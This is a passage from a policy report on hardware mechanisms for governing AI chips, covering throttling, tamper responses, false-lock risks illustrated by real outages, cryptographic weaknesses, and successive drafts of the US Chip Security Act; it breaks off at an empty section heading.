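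Graduated failure makes the trade-off less severe because a chip that loses contact faces a mild consequence first and a harsher one later. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recommends this approach for chips that must report regularly to an oversight body, where a missed report would restrict the chip's capabilities without shutting it down. Petrie and colleagues similarly suggest a restricted mode for chips that cannot confirm they are in an allowed location.

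Nvidia's virtual-GPU software already restricts unlicensed machines in steps. According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for version 16, a virtual machine without a license starts at full capability. After 20 minutes, the software limits graphics to 15 frames per second and slows programs that use CUDA, the Nvidia general-computing platform that much AI software depends on. After 24 hours, the limit falls to 3 frames per second and CUDA stops working. The restrictions end when the machine gets a license, according to Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference*.

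Version 20 also disables CUDA on unlicensed machines. Nvidia's *Luxmark causes a segmentation fault on an unlicensed Linux client* (2026) reports that this causes the program Luxmark to crash, which Nvidia again does not consider a bug. The later steps can therefore look to users more like a fault than a slowdown.

The steps give an administrator a day to notice a missing license before CUDA stops. They would be too lenient for a gating chip, because the timer starts when the virtual machine boots. Restarting an unlicensed machine would presumably give it another 20 minutes at full speed. Nvidia does not need to close every such gap, and for some uses of its software it relies on the license agreement alone. A gating chip would need either a timer that does not reset on restart or a rule that the chip runs slowly until it has a license.

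A chip could also slow AI work in hardware. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose restricting a GPU's memory system while leaving its arithmetic circuits alone. Language models move so much data that they slow down sharply when it arrives late. Three of the design's four controls act on the L2 cache, a fast memory that all the processor cores share. One reduces the cache's usable size, another delays requests to it, and the third limits how often it can reply. The fourth control limits how many parts of the smaller memory inside each core can be in use at once.

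Ma and Forzani tested the controls in AccelSim, a program that simulates a GPU cycle by cycle, using a model of Nvidia's A100. They looked separately at the two phases of running a language model: reading the user's prompt, and writing the answer one piece at a time. These were the losses of speed at the tightest setting, an eighth of the normal resource or eight times the normal delay:

| Control | Loss when reading a prompt | Loss when writing an answer |
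|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Slower L2 cache | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer replies from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% |
| Less access to memory inside each core | 63% | 17% |

No single control slows both phases strongly, so a chip would need at least two. Estimates for three complete models (DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B) followed the same pattern. Each control adds very little circuitry, at most about 10,700 one-bit storage elements.

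The controls change setting in a single clock cycle, but the effect takes longer to settle. For the limits on cache replies and core memory, the simulated chip reached a steady lower speed within 7,000 cycles. Shrinking the cache took about 80,000 cycles, because data already in the closed part stays usable until other data replaces it. At the A100's 1.41 GHz, that is about 57 microseconds. (The paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently a slip in the units.)

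Ma and Forzani also ran six programs from scientific computing, graphics and data conversion. The cache controls slowed all of them far less than the language model. So did the limit on core memory, except for one simulation program that relies heavily on that memory. Switching off processor cores, by contrast, slowed nearly everything. With the cache controls, a data center that runs both scientific simulations and AI could therefore lose much of its AI capacity and keep most of the rest. But this selectivity would not help a hospital that depends on a language model, because the controls slow useful and dangerous models alike.

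An 80% loss of performance is also a modest form of control. Jobs take five times as long, but an owner could make up the difference with five times as many chips. Under the RAND design, which falls back to 1% of normal performance, the owner would need a hundred times as many. The simulations covered only running finished models, so the effect on training is less certain. Throttling at this level seems useful as an early step that gives owners a reason to fix the problem, followed by a harsher step if they don't.

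Ma and Forzani treat the decision to throttle as a separate problem. One trigger they consider is a signed message from a trusted authority, though they acknowledge that an adversary may try to block it. An expiring license, the usual fix, would solve this because the chip would run slowly by default and at full speed only while the license lasted.

### Work that is always allowed

A baseline ruleset restricts what a chip may do without approval, rather than how fast it runs. In the version Petrie and colleagues describe, a chip whose license or rules had expired could still run a limited set of computations, and nobody could revoke that permission. They compare this to a bill of rights because it limits the certifier's power over the owner.

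The baseline could allow any work on a small enough group of chips. Each chip would verify the size of its group and check that the group's outside connection was too slow for it to join a larger cluster. Petrie and colleagues argue that little would be lost, since anyone planning small-scale misuse could find ordinary chips for it.

The baseline could also allow programs that the authorities had signed as safe, such as a popular language model with its safeguards in place or a common scientific simulation. Most chips that only run finished models might then never need a license, and owners would apply for one mainly to develop new models. A hospital's approved model would keep working at full speed through any outage, so for essential services this option is better than throttling.

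A baseline is hard to get right because it is permanent, which is also how it protects the owner. Nobody could reliably force owners to install a correction, so a loophole might stay open for the life of the chip. An approved model's dangers might become clear only long after its release, too late to withdraw the approval. If individual states could grant themselves such approvals, they could undermine rules they had agreed with others. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion report about treaties, concludes that a baseline would be very difficult to build into early versions of the hardware. Throttling is cruder but probably easier to build, since the chip does not have to recognize approved programs.

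The companion report also considers a certifier made up of several states that are all reachable but cannot agree. In its basic scheme, every state in the group has to sign each new version of the rules, and each version expires after a set time, so every chip would lock down if negotiations failed. A state that had found a way to unlock its own chips could refuse to sign in order to disable everyone else's.

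The proposed remedy is to let fewer states, perhaps a majority, extend the life of the current rules. This would keep the chips running during a dispute. But if a single state could grant an extension, it could publicly agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centers. If an extension needed a majority of three states, any two could threaten to withhold it unless the third met their demands.

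A baseline that allowed most everyday work would make these extensions unnecessary, because the expiry of the rules would no longer be a disaster. But according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, major states would probably still reject an indefinite halt to their most advanced AI research.

### Tamper alarms and permanent disablement

Permanently disabling a chip is hard to justify when a license is missing, because the license might arrive the next day. It is easier to justify after physical tampering, because an attacker who has opened the enclosure may be about to remove the lock, and the certifier's refusals would then have no effect.

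Petrie and Aarne would match the response to what the enclosure protects. If the aim is to keep data confidential, the device should delete its data and secret keys. Other people also need to know about the tampering, so that nobody trusts that accelerator again. Each accelerator could, for example, send a frequent "all OK" signal, and inspectors could investigate any that miss one.

If the aim is to keep the owner bound by rules in the future, the device has to disable the accelerator before the attacker reaches the lock. Petrie and Aarne list three ways to do it:

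- Capacitors that charge during normal operation could release a destructive voltage into critical parts of the chip. Manufacturers could add these to existing designs.
- Thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny connections that close permanently under high voltage, could scramble a chip that needs them in a particular pattern. Engineers would have to build these in from the start.
- Nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, could destroy parts of the chip's surface. This is the most experimental option.

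A recoverable response is sometimes enough. Petrie suggests circuits that detect voltage glitches, brief disturbances in the power supply that attackers use to make a chip skip a security check. When the circuits detected one, a security block would reset its allowance to zero and halt until it received a new license. A false alarm would then interrupt the chip's use until the license was renewed, whereas with any of the destructive methods the owner would lose the chip.

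Petrie and Aarne require false alarms to be rare but do not set a figure. If each chip had a false alarm once in 10,000 years on average, an owner of 100,000 chips would lose about ten a year. Some of the proposed sensors detect high or rapidly changing temperatures, and a modern accelerator can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so a cooling failure might resemble an attack. Large enclosures would be quicker to design than small ones, but a single false alarm in a large enclosure could destroy every accelerator inside. Petrie and colleagues would keep the alarm circuits entirely separate from the supervising processor so that nobody could set them off remotely.

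## How could a fail-closed chip be stopped by accident or by attack?

A fail-closed chip stops whenever it does not receive valid permission, even if its owner has done nothing wrong. This makes it much easier to stop than to unlock. An attacker would have to bypass most of the security blocks to unlock a chip that contains thousands of them, but could stop the chip by interrupting the delivery of its licenses at a single point. An accident could interrupt delivery in the same way. One of Petrie's security goals for the design is that nobody should be able to use the blocks to prevent legitimate work.

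For the owner, the main question is how to get the chip back. After a temporary stop, a new license or a restored connection is enough. Bricking makes the chip unusable until its maker repairs it, or permanently. Several causes can have either result, depending on the design:

| Cause | How it stops a chip | How many chips it stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired certificate | Chips or license servers reject messages that are otherwise valid | All that depend on the certificate | Temporary, if they can accept a replacement |
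| Faulty update | New firmware crashes or misreads licenses | All that installed it | Temporary if the chip can still load a correction, otherwise bricking |
| False alarm | A sensor or usage meter reports an attack that did not happen | Usually one, though a cooling failure could set off many | Temporary if the response is to cancel a license, bricking if it is to destroy the chip |
| Defective lock circuit | A security block halts and cannot restart | One, or a whole product line if the design is at fault | Bricking, because nobody can repair a circuit inside a finished chip |
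| Destroyed signing keys | Nobody can sign new licenses | All that carry the matching public key | Bricking if the public key is in the silicon, repairable if it is in firmware |
| Cut network | Renewals do not arrive | All at the site or in the region | Temporary |
| Compromised certifier | An intruder shuts down licensing or sends harmful commands | Up to all of them | Temporary if the intruder can only withhold licenses, bricking if the chips obey more powerful commands |

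Some designs could also permanently disable a chip through ordinary use. Petrie describes a variant of the security block that records each license in write-once memory, with about 2,000 bits for five years of daily licenses. Those licenses would use 1,826 bits and leave 174 for restarts, or about 35 a year. A block with no bits left could never accept another license. Writing a bit also requires a high voltage, and several blocks would probably share its source. If that source failed, the blocks would have to refuse new licenses or accept them without recording them, which would let an owner reuse them.

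### How rare would false locks have to be?

Suppose that a properly licensed chip locks by mistake once per million chip-days on average. A single chip would then run for about 2,700 years between false locks, which sounds very reliable. But a large cluster has many chips. If the faults are independent, the chance that all 100,000 chips in a cluster get through a day is

(1 − 10^-6)^100,000 ≈ e^-0.1 ≈ 0.905.

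The cluster would have about a 9.5% chance each day of losing at least one chip to a false lock. On average, it would have one false lock every ten days.

Losing one chip every ten days hardly matters if the chips are working on separate jobs. If they are all working on one training run, a single stopped chip can halt the whole run until the operator replaces it and restarts from the last saved snapshot. Operators of clusters this large already deal with ordinary hardware faults more often than that, so the extra stoppages would probably be no worse than a nuisance.

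The security blocks make it much harder to achieve. If a chip has 10,000 blocks, any of which can stop it, and each block locks by mistake with probability p per day, the chip's own rate is about 10,000 × p. Keeping that at one in a million requires

p = 10^-6 ÷ 10,000 = 10^-10 per day,

or one false lock per block every 27 million years. If each block were only as reliable as the whole chip in the first calculation, the cluster would lose about 1,000 chips a day.

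This target is harder to meet for some types of fault than for others. Factory tests can catch many permanent defects before sale, and Petrie expects the methods that manufacturers already use for other chip components to work for security blocks too. A passing error, such as a garbled license, does no harm if the block can try again before its allowance runs out. If the block renews once a day, can make three attempts each time, and errors are independent, each attempt could fail as often as once in 2,150 times and the block would still meet the target, because (1/2,150)^3 is about 10^-10. Retries would not help if the block itself broke down in use.

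A designer could also let the chip switch off only the region around a halted block, much as manufacturers already sell chips with some faulty cores disabled. This would weaken the lock a little, because an attacker could unlock one region and use it alone. But the attacker would get only a fraction of the chip's speed, so the weaker security might be acceptable.

Defenses against tampering can lock a chip by mistake. In the 2024 firmware design, Petrie suggests comparing several usage meters and discarding the rest of the current license if they disagree. An honest owner with a faulty meter would then lose up to a full license, and the chip would stop if it had no spare license.

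### When every chip has the same fault

The first calculation assumed that chips fail independently. If so, the 100,000-chip cluster would lose three or more chips on the same day about once in 18 years, and the chance of losing all 100,000 on one day would be one in 10^600,000. But chips of the same model have the same circuit design and usually the same firmware, and they may all depend on one certifier and one public key. A fault in any of these could stop the whole cluster at once. Nvidia has cited the risk of a single point of failure as an argument against kill switches in general.

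Independent faults at the assumed rate would cause about 36.5 chip stoppages a year. A shared fault that stopped all 100,000 chips would cause the same yearly average if it happened once in 2,740 years, and 274 times as many stoppages if it happened once a decade. Improving each block from one false lock in 10^9 days to one in 10^10 would therefore barely reduce the total if the licensing service failed completely every ten years. Spare chips would not help either, since they would have the same lock.

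Mixing several types of security block, as Petrie recommends, makes a chip harder to unlock, because an attacker would have to defeat most of the types. It also makes the chip easier to stop, because a design fault in any one type could halt it. If each of five types had a 1% chance of a serious fault over the chip's life, the chance that at least one was faulty would be 4.9%.

No gating chips are in use, so nobody has measured how often shared faults would occur. Four outages in other systems show how such faults can happen. All four are well known because they were large, so they are not a representative sample for estimating frequency.

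### Two expired certificates

At 4:30 a.m. on December 6, 2018, the British mobile network O2 lost its data services. According to *O2 network outage* (2019), a report by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, the failure affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, and at times people also could not make calls or receive messages. A security certificate in network software from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson had expired, which Ericsson also identified as the main cause in its *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018).

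Nine minutes later, the Japanese carrier SoftBank detected failures in all of its Ericsson packet switches, the machines that route mobile data. SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018) adds that the same software failed at the same time at carriers in 11 countries, after running without trouble at SoftBank for nine months. SoftBank restored its service in 4 hours and 25 minutes by going back to an older version of the software. O2 needed almost 23 hours. It took about 12 hours to find a fix, then restored services in stages so that returning traffic would not overload the network.

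Ofcom concluded that O2 had taken all appropriate steps. Nobody had told the company that the software contained a fixed certificate, and its acceptance tests could not reasonably have found one.

Of the four outages, this one most closely resembles a mass failure of gating chips. The equipment and network were intact, but a date had passed and a check began to fail everywhere. Chips could give more warning. If they renewed seven-day licenses daily, at times spread over the day, a failure at the certifier would show up within minutes as missed renewals, and no chip would stop for about six days. But the chips would be harder to restore. SoftBank recovered by reinstalling old software, whereas Petrie's firmware lock depends on preventing the installation of older firmware, which might not contain the lock. The manufacturer would have to write, test and sign a new version while the chips stood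 idle.

Firefox had a similar failure on May 4, 2019. The browser accepts only add-ons (small programs that extend it) signed by its developer, Mozilla. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) explains that each of the more than 15,000 add-ons had its own certificate, but nearly all of these depended on one shared intermediate certificate. When that certificate expired, most add-ons stopped working. Chips with individual licenses would likewise depend on the key that signs their licenses.

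Saint-Andre and Miller (2019), in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*, found that a replacement certificate already existed and that the teams running the signing servers knew the old one was about to expire, so a reminder would not have prevented the outage. The teams believed that Firefox did not check the dates on signing certificates, but Mozilla had turned off the check only for the individual certificates. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) adds that nobody had tested how the browser would behave on future dates. A certifier could run such a test cheaply by keeping a few chips and a license server with their clocks set some weeks ahead.

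Mozilla began sending out a repair in under nine hours, and the repair took another 6 to 12 hours to reach most users. Part of the delay came from good security practice. Mozilla kept its most important key offline in a hardware security module, a device that signs messages without releasing the key, and an engineer had to drive to where it was stored. The team then produced several certificates that were not quite right, and testing each one took an hour or two. Petrie recommends hardware security modules for licensing keys as well, so a certifier should expect similar delays in an emergency.

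One of Mozilla's first steps was to tell browsers that had not yet rechecked their add-ons to skip the check, which in effect made them fail open. This worked because each browser rechecked only about once a day, so many had not yet run the check since the certificate expired. If a gating chip accepted a command like this, anyone who could forge or steal the command could bypass the lock.

### A faulty update and a hostile command

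The American company CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes how the company released a routine file of detection rules at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, and withdrew it 78 minutes later because it was crashing Windows. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many ran critical services.

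CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. The definition for a new kind of rule listed 21 inputs, but the program that applied the rules received only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program had never needed to read it, in testing or in use. One of the July rules required a specific value, so the program tried to read the missing input and crashed. A separate checking tool had approved the file because it was also designed for 21 inputs.

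Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had already crashed, and Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of CrowdStrike installations were online.

These machines stopped because a program crashed, not because a check refused permission. But a gating chip's firmware, like CrowdStrike's driver, would run early. The driver loads early to catch malicious software that starts before most other programs, and the firmware would run before the chip could do any useful work. If an update to that firmware crashed before the chip could load a correction, the owner would have to send the chip back to its maker. A small recovery program in memory that updates cannot change would reduce this risk.

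CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such files to a small group of machines first, then to larger groups. A certifier could do the same with firmware, though new rules would take longer to reach everyone. CrowdStrike's other main remedy was to give customers more control over when and where updates install. That suits software that protects the customer, but the owner of a gating chip could use the same control to put off an unwelcome rule indefinitely.

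The attack on the satellite company Viasat shows what an intruder could do with a certifier's systems. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), someone entered the management network of its KA-SAT broadband service on February 24, 2022, through a misconfigured remote-access device. The intruder then sent legitimate management commands to many home modems at once, overwriting key data in their memory. Tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe went offline, many within about 45 minutes. The abstract of the DEF CON talk *Defending KA-SAT* reports that Viasat's engineers identified the overwritten memory within 36 hours, and that separate attacks on the network continued for many weeks.

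Viasat says a factory reset could fully restore the modems. Some customers received repairs over the air. For others, replacement was quickest, and by March 30, nearly five weeks after the attack, the company had shipped almost 30,000 new modems. Bricking in this weaker sense can still be expensive. Replacing 30,000 AI accelerators would cost far more, and manufacturers might not have that many to send.

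Digital signatures might not have stopped this attack, because an intruder who controls the system that issues commands could have it sign them too. Limiting what the commands can do would offer more protection. Petrie's security blocks accept only one kind of message, a license, which can extend a chip's permission but never shorten it. An intruder at the certifier could cut off the supply of licenses, and chips would halt as theirs ran out, but they would start again once the certifier recovered. The risk of lasting damage from a remote attack comes mainly from features added to licensing, such as letting the certifier replace firmware or trigger self-destruction.

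### Lost keys, stolen keys and cut cables

Petrie considers three threats to the licensing system outside the chip: destroyed keys, stolen keys and a broken network.

Destroying every copy of the signing key would permanently disable every chip that depends on it, because the matching public key is part of the chip's wiring and can't be replaced. Petrie recommends several encrypted backups in different places, certified hardware security modules, and strict control over who can enter the buildings that hold them. Backups protect against a fire or a single saboteur, but less well against lost backup passwords or a corrupted key copied to every backup. Each extra copy also gives a thief another chance to steal the key. Hardware security modules prevent an intruder from copying the key, but not from deleting it or cutting off access to it.

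In the firmware design, by contrast, the chips could keep working if the regulator lost its private key, because the manufacturer could replace the public key with an update. For the security blocks, Petrie preferred a hardwired key, partly because it reduces the risk of someone setting the wrong key after manufacture. One compromise would be to wire in two public keys and store the second private key for use only if the first is lost.

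A thief who stole the key could issue extra licenses but could not stop anyone's chip. The certifier could not cancel a key fixed in the silicon, so the lock would be permanently useless on those chips. Petrie's main remedy is a quorum, in which several independent parties must cooperate to sign. This makes theft harder but can make loss more likely. If all three parties in a quorum must sign, losing any one key permanently disables every chip, whereas a system that needs only two of the three survives that loss.

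Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage if a key is stolen. This would also help if a key were lost, and it is the only one of these measures that would limit a shared fault to some chips instead of all of them.

If the network fails, Petrie relies on satellite links, couriers and licenses that last for days. A courier could carry the requests from 100,000 chips on a memory stick, since at about 10 kilobytes per chip they come to one gigabyte. But the journey takes time, and a power cut at the data center before the courier returned would probably waste the trip, because the blocks would generate new random numbers when they restarted and the licenses on their way would no longer match. A satellite link is faster, but an attacker could disrupt it too, as happened to Viasat's customers.

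None of this helps if the network and the keys are intact but the certifier's own service is down or under an intruder's control. Petrie's paper does not address how a certifier decides whom to approve, so its countermeasures do not cover an intruder who removes honest owners from the approved list. A second, independent licensing service could keep those owners' chips running, but it could also keep a chip running that the first service had good reason to stop. The choice between those risks depends on who should have the power to disable a chip deliberately.

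### Cryptography that nobody can update

In Petrie's main design, the method for checking signatures is as permanent as the public key. Each block contains a circuit for ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme based on elliptic curves, so a finished chip cannot switch to a new scheme with an update, as a browser can. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new circuits take up to four years to reach all the leading chips. If the chips then run for five years, a scheme chosen in December 2026 may have to remain secure until about the end of 2035.

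If someone learned to forge signatures sooner, the immediate effect would be to unlock chips. If the certifier responded by retiring the scheme and refusing to sign more licenses, honest owners' chips would stop, while forgers would keep theirs running with forged licenses. It would make more sense to keep issuing licenses and accept that the lock no longer worked. The danger of bricking would be greater if the chip used the same scheme to check firmware updates, because a forger who could reach the chip could install firmware that disabled it.

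Signature schemes weaken as better attacks are found. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with human cryptographers, had found easier ways to attack RSA, an older scheme, when it uses 1,024-bit keys. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that one result makes signatures easier to forge and the other makes keys easier to factor, while keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Most software can switch to longer keys in response, but a lock circuit built only for 1,024-bit numbers could not.

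A warning the following month concerned Petrie's choice more directly. On December 2, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the agency's explanation that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in current use. Tsai also quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, which ECDSA uses. The next day, Google and Mozilla announced they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

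This does not mean that anyone can forge an ECDSA license today. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they advised businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials also see no immediate threat. It describes the ability to change algorithms as the real measure of readiness, and a chip with a single hardwired scheme cannot change algorithms.

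Petrie anticipated this problem and recommends building several schemes into each chip, some of them resistant to quantum computers. Newer schemes can also weaken. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an AI-assisted attack on HAWK, a candidate for a future post-quantum signature standard, that halves its effective key size, so a break that used to take 2^n steps now takes about 2^(n/2). In November 2026, Anthropic published further results that lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the mathematics behind the existing standard ML-DSA, but Mowshowitz quotes the company as saying that they pose no practical threat at the key sizes in use. With a mixture of schemes, one broken algorithm would not unlock the chip. That seems worth the extra risk of a design fault, because it is hard to predict which scheme will last.

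Petrie also sketches a block that uses no cryptography. It would hold 10,000 secret random bits, with a copy at the certifier, and each license would have to reveal 50 bits that the block chose at random. No mathematical discovery could break this scheme, but each license would weaken it. After about 100 licenses, up to half the secret would be exposed, and an attacker limited to one guess a second could forge a license in roughly a year. Monthly licenses for five years would use 60 of the 100, leaving 40 for restarts, or eight a year. At a site with an unreliable power supply, the certifier might eventually have to choose between weaker security and letting the chip stop working. The certifier would also have to protect its copy of the secrets, 1.25 terabytes for a million chips with 1,000 such blocks each. Losing that copy would brick the chips, as losing a signing key would.

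## Would the proposed US chip security rules require a kill switch?

No version of the Chip Security Act, the main US proposal for security checks on exported AI chips, would itself require a kill switch. The bill would make exporters verify where their chips are, or at least whether anyone has diverted them, and report problems to the government. A chip that failed the check would keep running. The first version, from May 2025, could have led to remote disablement, because it required the government to study ways to change how smuggled chips function and then mandate any it judged appropriate. A July 2025 draft largely removed that possibility. In early December 2026 the bill was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill.

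### The bill as introduced

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate bill, S. 1705, on May 8, 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House bill, H.R. 3447, a week later. The official record, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), lists eight original sponsors, four from each party. One of the Democrats, Bill Foster, has also called for a license that would stop smuggled chips from working.

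AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text of the House bill as *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025). The bill covers four categories on the Commerce Department's list of export-controlled goods, two for advanced chips and two for computers that contain them, along with any similar categories that replace them. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, Commerce would have to require every covered product to have "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before it is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical.

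The mechanism also had to use techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law. That would exclude the off-switches that Petrie and others have designed, since none has a working prototype. The bill required only verification and contained no rule for what a chip should do if nobody could verify its location.

Under the proposed rules, anyone with an export license would have to report promptly to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, after getting credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. In practice, the chip would fail open, meaning it would keep working.

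The requirement did not apply to chips sold inside the United States, so a smuggler who bought them there and took them abroad would have no reason to add the mechanism. Chips already overseas would need it only when someone re-exported or transferred them, and a smuggler would not follow that rule either. Manufacturers might still put the mechanism in every chip because making two versions is inconvenient, but the bill did not require this.

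A second stage of the bill came much closer to a kill switch. Within a year, Commerce would have to assess whether to add further mechanisms. The assessment had to cover:

- ways to prevent tampering;
- "workload verification", which means checking what kind of work a chip is doing;
- "methods to modify the functionality" of chips that someone had acquired illicitly;
- any other method that Commerce considered appropriate for preventing unauthorized use.

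Commerce would estimate each method's cost, its effect on performance, the risk of new vulnerabilities and how much an adversary would have to spend to defeat it at scale. If Commerce found any mechanism appropriate, it would have to require that mechanism, without another vote in Congress, within two years of finishing the assessment, or at most three years after the bill became law.

"Modify the functionality" is broad enough to cover both slowing a chip's memory system, as Ma and Forzani propose, and shutting the chip down. The bill also let Commerce choose mechanisms to serve any national security or foreign policy objective it considered appropriate, well beyond catching smugglers. A foreign buyer who read these clauses together could reasonably conclude that Congress was giving Commerce the authority to order a kill switch, though not ordering one itself.

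The Senate bill had a similar structure. Commerce would conduct the study with the Secretary of Defense, according to *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries* (2025), from Senator Tom Cotton's office. The office said the second stage had a longer timeline because developing a new generation of chips takes years. This suggests that the sponsors were considering changes to the chips themselves, since a software check would not need to wait for new hardware.

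### Chips that would not boot

In early May 2025, shortly before the House bill appeared, news reports described a bill that Foster was planning. It would direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips after their sale and for preventing chips from booting, or starting up, if they were not properly licensed under export controls.

"Licensed" meant something different here than in Petrie's designs. An export license is a legal permit for a sale, which a chip cannot check. Someone would have to turn the permit into a signed message that the chip could check, and the chip would then be a gating chip that failed closed at startup. Such a check would be weaker than an expiring license. A smuggler could leave a running chip switched on, and a chip sold legally and later diverted might already hold its permission. To catch the diverted chip, the rule would need to require renewals or a location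 check at every start.

The Chip Security Act's main requirement closely matches the tracking half of Foster's plan, but the bill does not include the plan's boot restriction. The closest it came was the study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips. Two other chip bills are now moving through Congress with it, but neither would restrict booting. One restricts chip sales to China, and the other restricts sales of chipmaking machines.

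Without a boot restriction in the bill, American officials could not stop or retrieve a chip that a check had found in a Chinese data center. They could only act against the people who had sold or moved it.

### The July 2025 draft excludes kill switches

On July 15, 2025, a draft substitute, U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), rewrote much of the bill and was the first version to address kill switches directly. Under its final clause, the bill should not be read as directing Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that undermine the chip's cybersecurity.

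Geofencing makes a device work only inside a permitted area. The draft excluded both geofencing and kill switches, thereby distinguishing a chip that reports its location from one that stops working because of its location.

The clause is weaker than a ban, however. A law that does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch may still leave it free to do so under other powers. The draft kept the broad national security purpose and Commerce's authority to require further mechanisms, now called "enhanced" ones. Commerce can also attach conditions to export licenses under existing law. A buyer who wanted certainty would need a clause that forbade Commerce from requiring a kill switch.

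Other changes in the draft support the same conclusion. The drafters renumbered the last item on the study list from IV to I, which implies that they deleted the three items before it, including workload verification and the methods for modifying smuggled chips. They also narrowed one aim of the study from preventing unauthorized "use, access, or exploitation" of chips to preventing their diversion. A kill switch would directly prevent unauthorized use by making a chip useless to whoever has it, but it would prevent diversion only by deterring it.

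The draft also made the main requirement easier to meet. It listed four kinds of acceptable mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's premises;
- periodic certification by a company with US headquarters that it still has secure control of all its chips;
- "ping-based" location verification, in which a trusted server exchanges messages with the chip, using software or firmware;
- any other method that Commerce decides can establish a chip's location with significant confidence.

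An inspector with a list of serial numbers could satisfy the first requirement without any change to the chip. Another clause stated that the bill did not direct Commerce to require location verification in hardware. Exporters would have a year instead of 180 days to comply, and Commerce could limit the covered products to those marketed for AI data centers.

The draft was less consistent about what would happen after the study. One passage replaced requirements with incentives, such as faster export licensing for chips with enhanced mechanisms. A later passage still obliged Commerce to require those mechanisms if it found them appropriate. The deadlines also conflicted, since Commerce would have two years to complete the study but only one year to report the results to Congress.

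### What the House committee approved

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026. The vote was 42–0, according to The Lobby News' bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025). Rehman (2026), who wants stricter controls, quotes and criticizes the bill's main clauses in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

The main requirement in this version is a mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". The original bill required verification of a chip's location, which is harder to establish. An inventory of a data center can show that a chip has not gone missing without measuring where it is. As in the July draft, either audits or location pings could meet the requirement, and Commerce decides which to accept.

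The reporting rule changed more, and it is the closest any version comes to a rule for failed checks. The original bill required an exporter to report only after obtaining credible information that something was wrong. Under the new wording, Commerce would have a year to write a regulation requiring a report to the department whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted. Companies would first have a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism.

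This is a strict way to treat ambiguous evidence, but the consequence is mild. Suppose an exporter has 100,000 chips abroad and network trouble prevents 1% of them from answering. If the chips failed closed, 1,000 of them would stop working. Under the committee's rule, all 1,000 would keep working, but the exporter's staff would have to spend time looking into them and might have to report some. If false alarms were very common, though, officials might stop paying attention to the reports.

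The three versions compare as follows:

| | Introduced, May 2025 | Draft substitute, July 2025 | House committee, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Mechanisms that verify location | Mechanisms that verify location, which can include audits and company certifications | A mechanism that can verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
| Deadline for it | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
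| What triggers a report | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | The same | A mechanism's failure to confirm that nobody has diverted the chip, including evidence of tampering |
| Deadline for the study of further mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| What follows the study | Commerce must require any mechanism it finds appropriate, within 2 years | The same, with incentives as well | Commerce may require such mechanisms, within 2 years |
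| Wording on disabling chips | A study of ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips | The bill does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing | None in the main requirement or the reporting rule |

The change from "must" to "may" in the March version gives Commerce more discretion. The secretary could still require the enhanced mechanisms, but could also decline to.

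Rehman objects mostly to the bill's slow timetable. If it became law in December 2026, exporters might not need basic mechanisms until December 2027, and enhanced ones might not be required until about December 2030. Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. That may be so, but the drafters had already lengthened them by July 2025, eight months before the association's public objections of March 2026. The deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner.

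### What the AI Action Plan recommends

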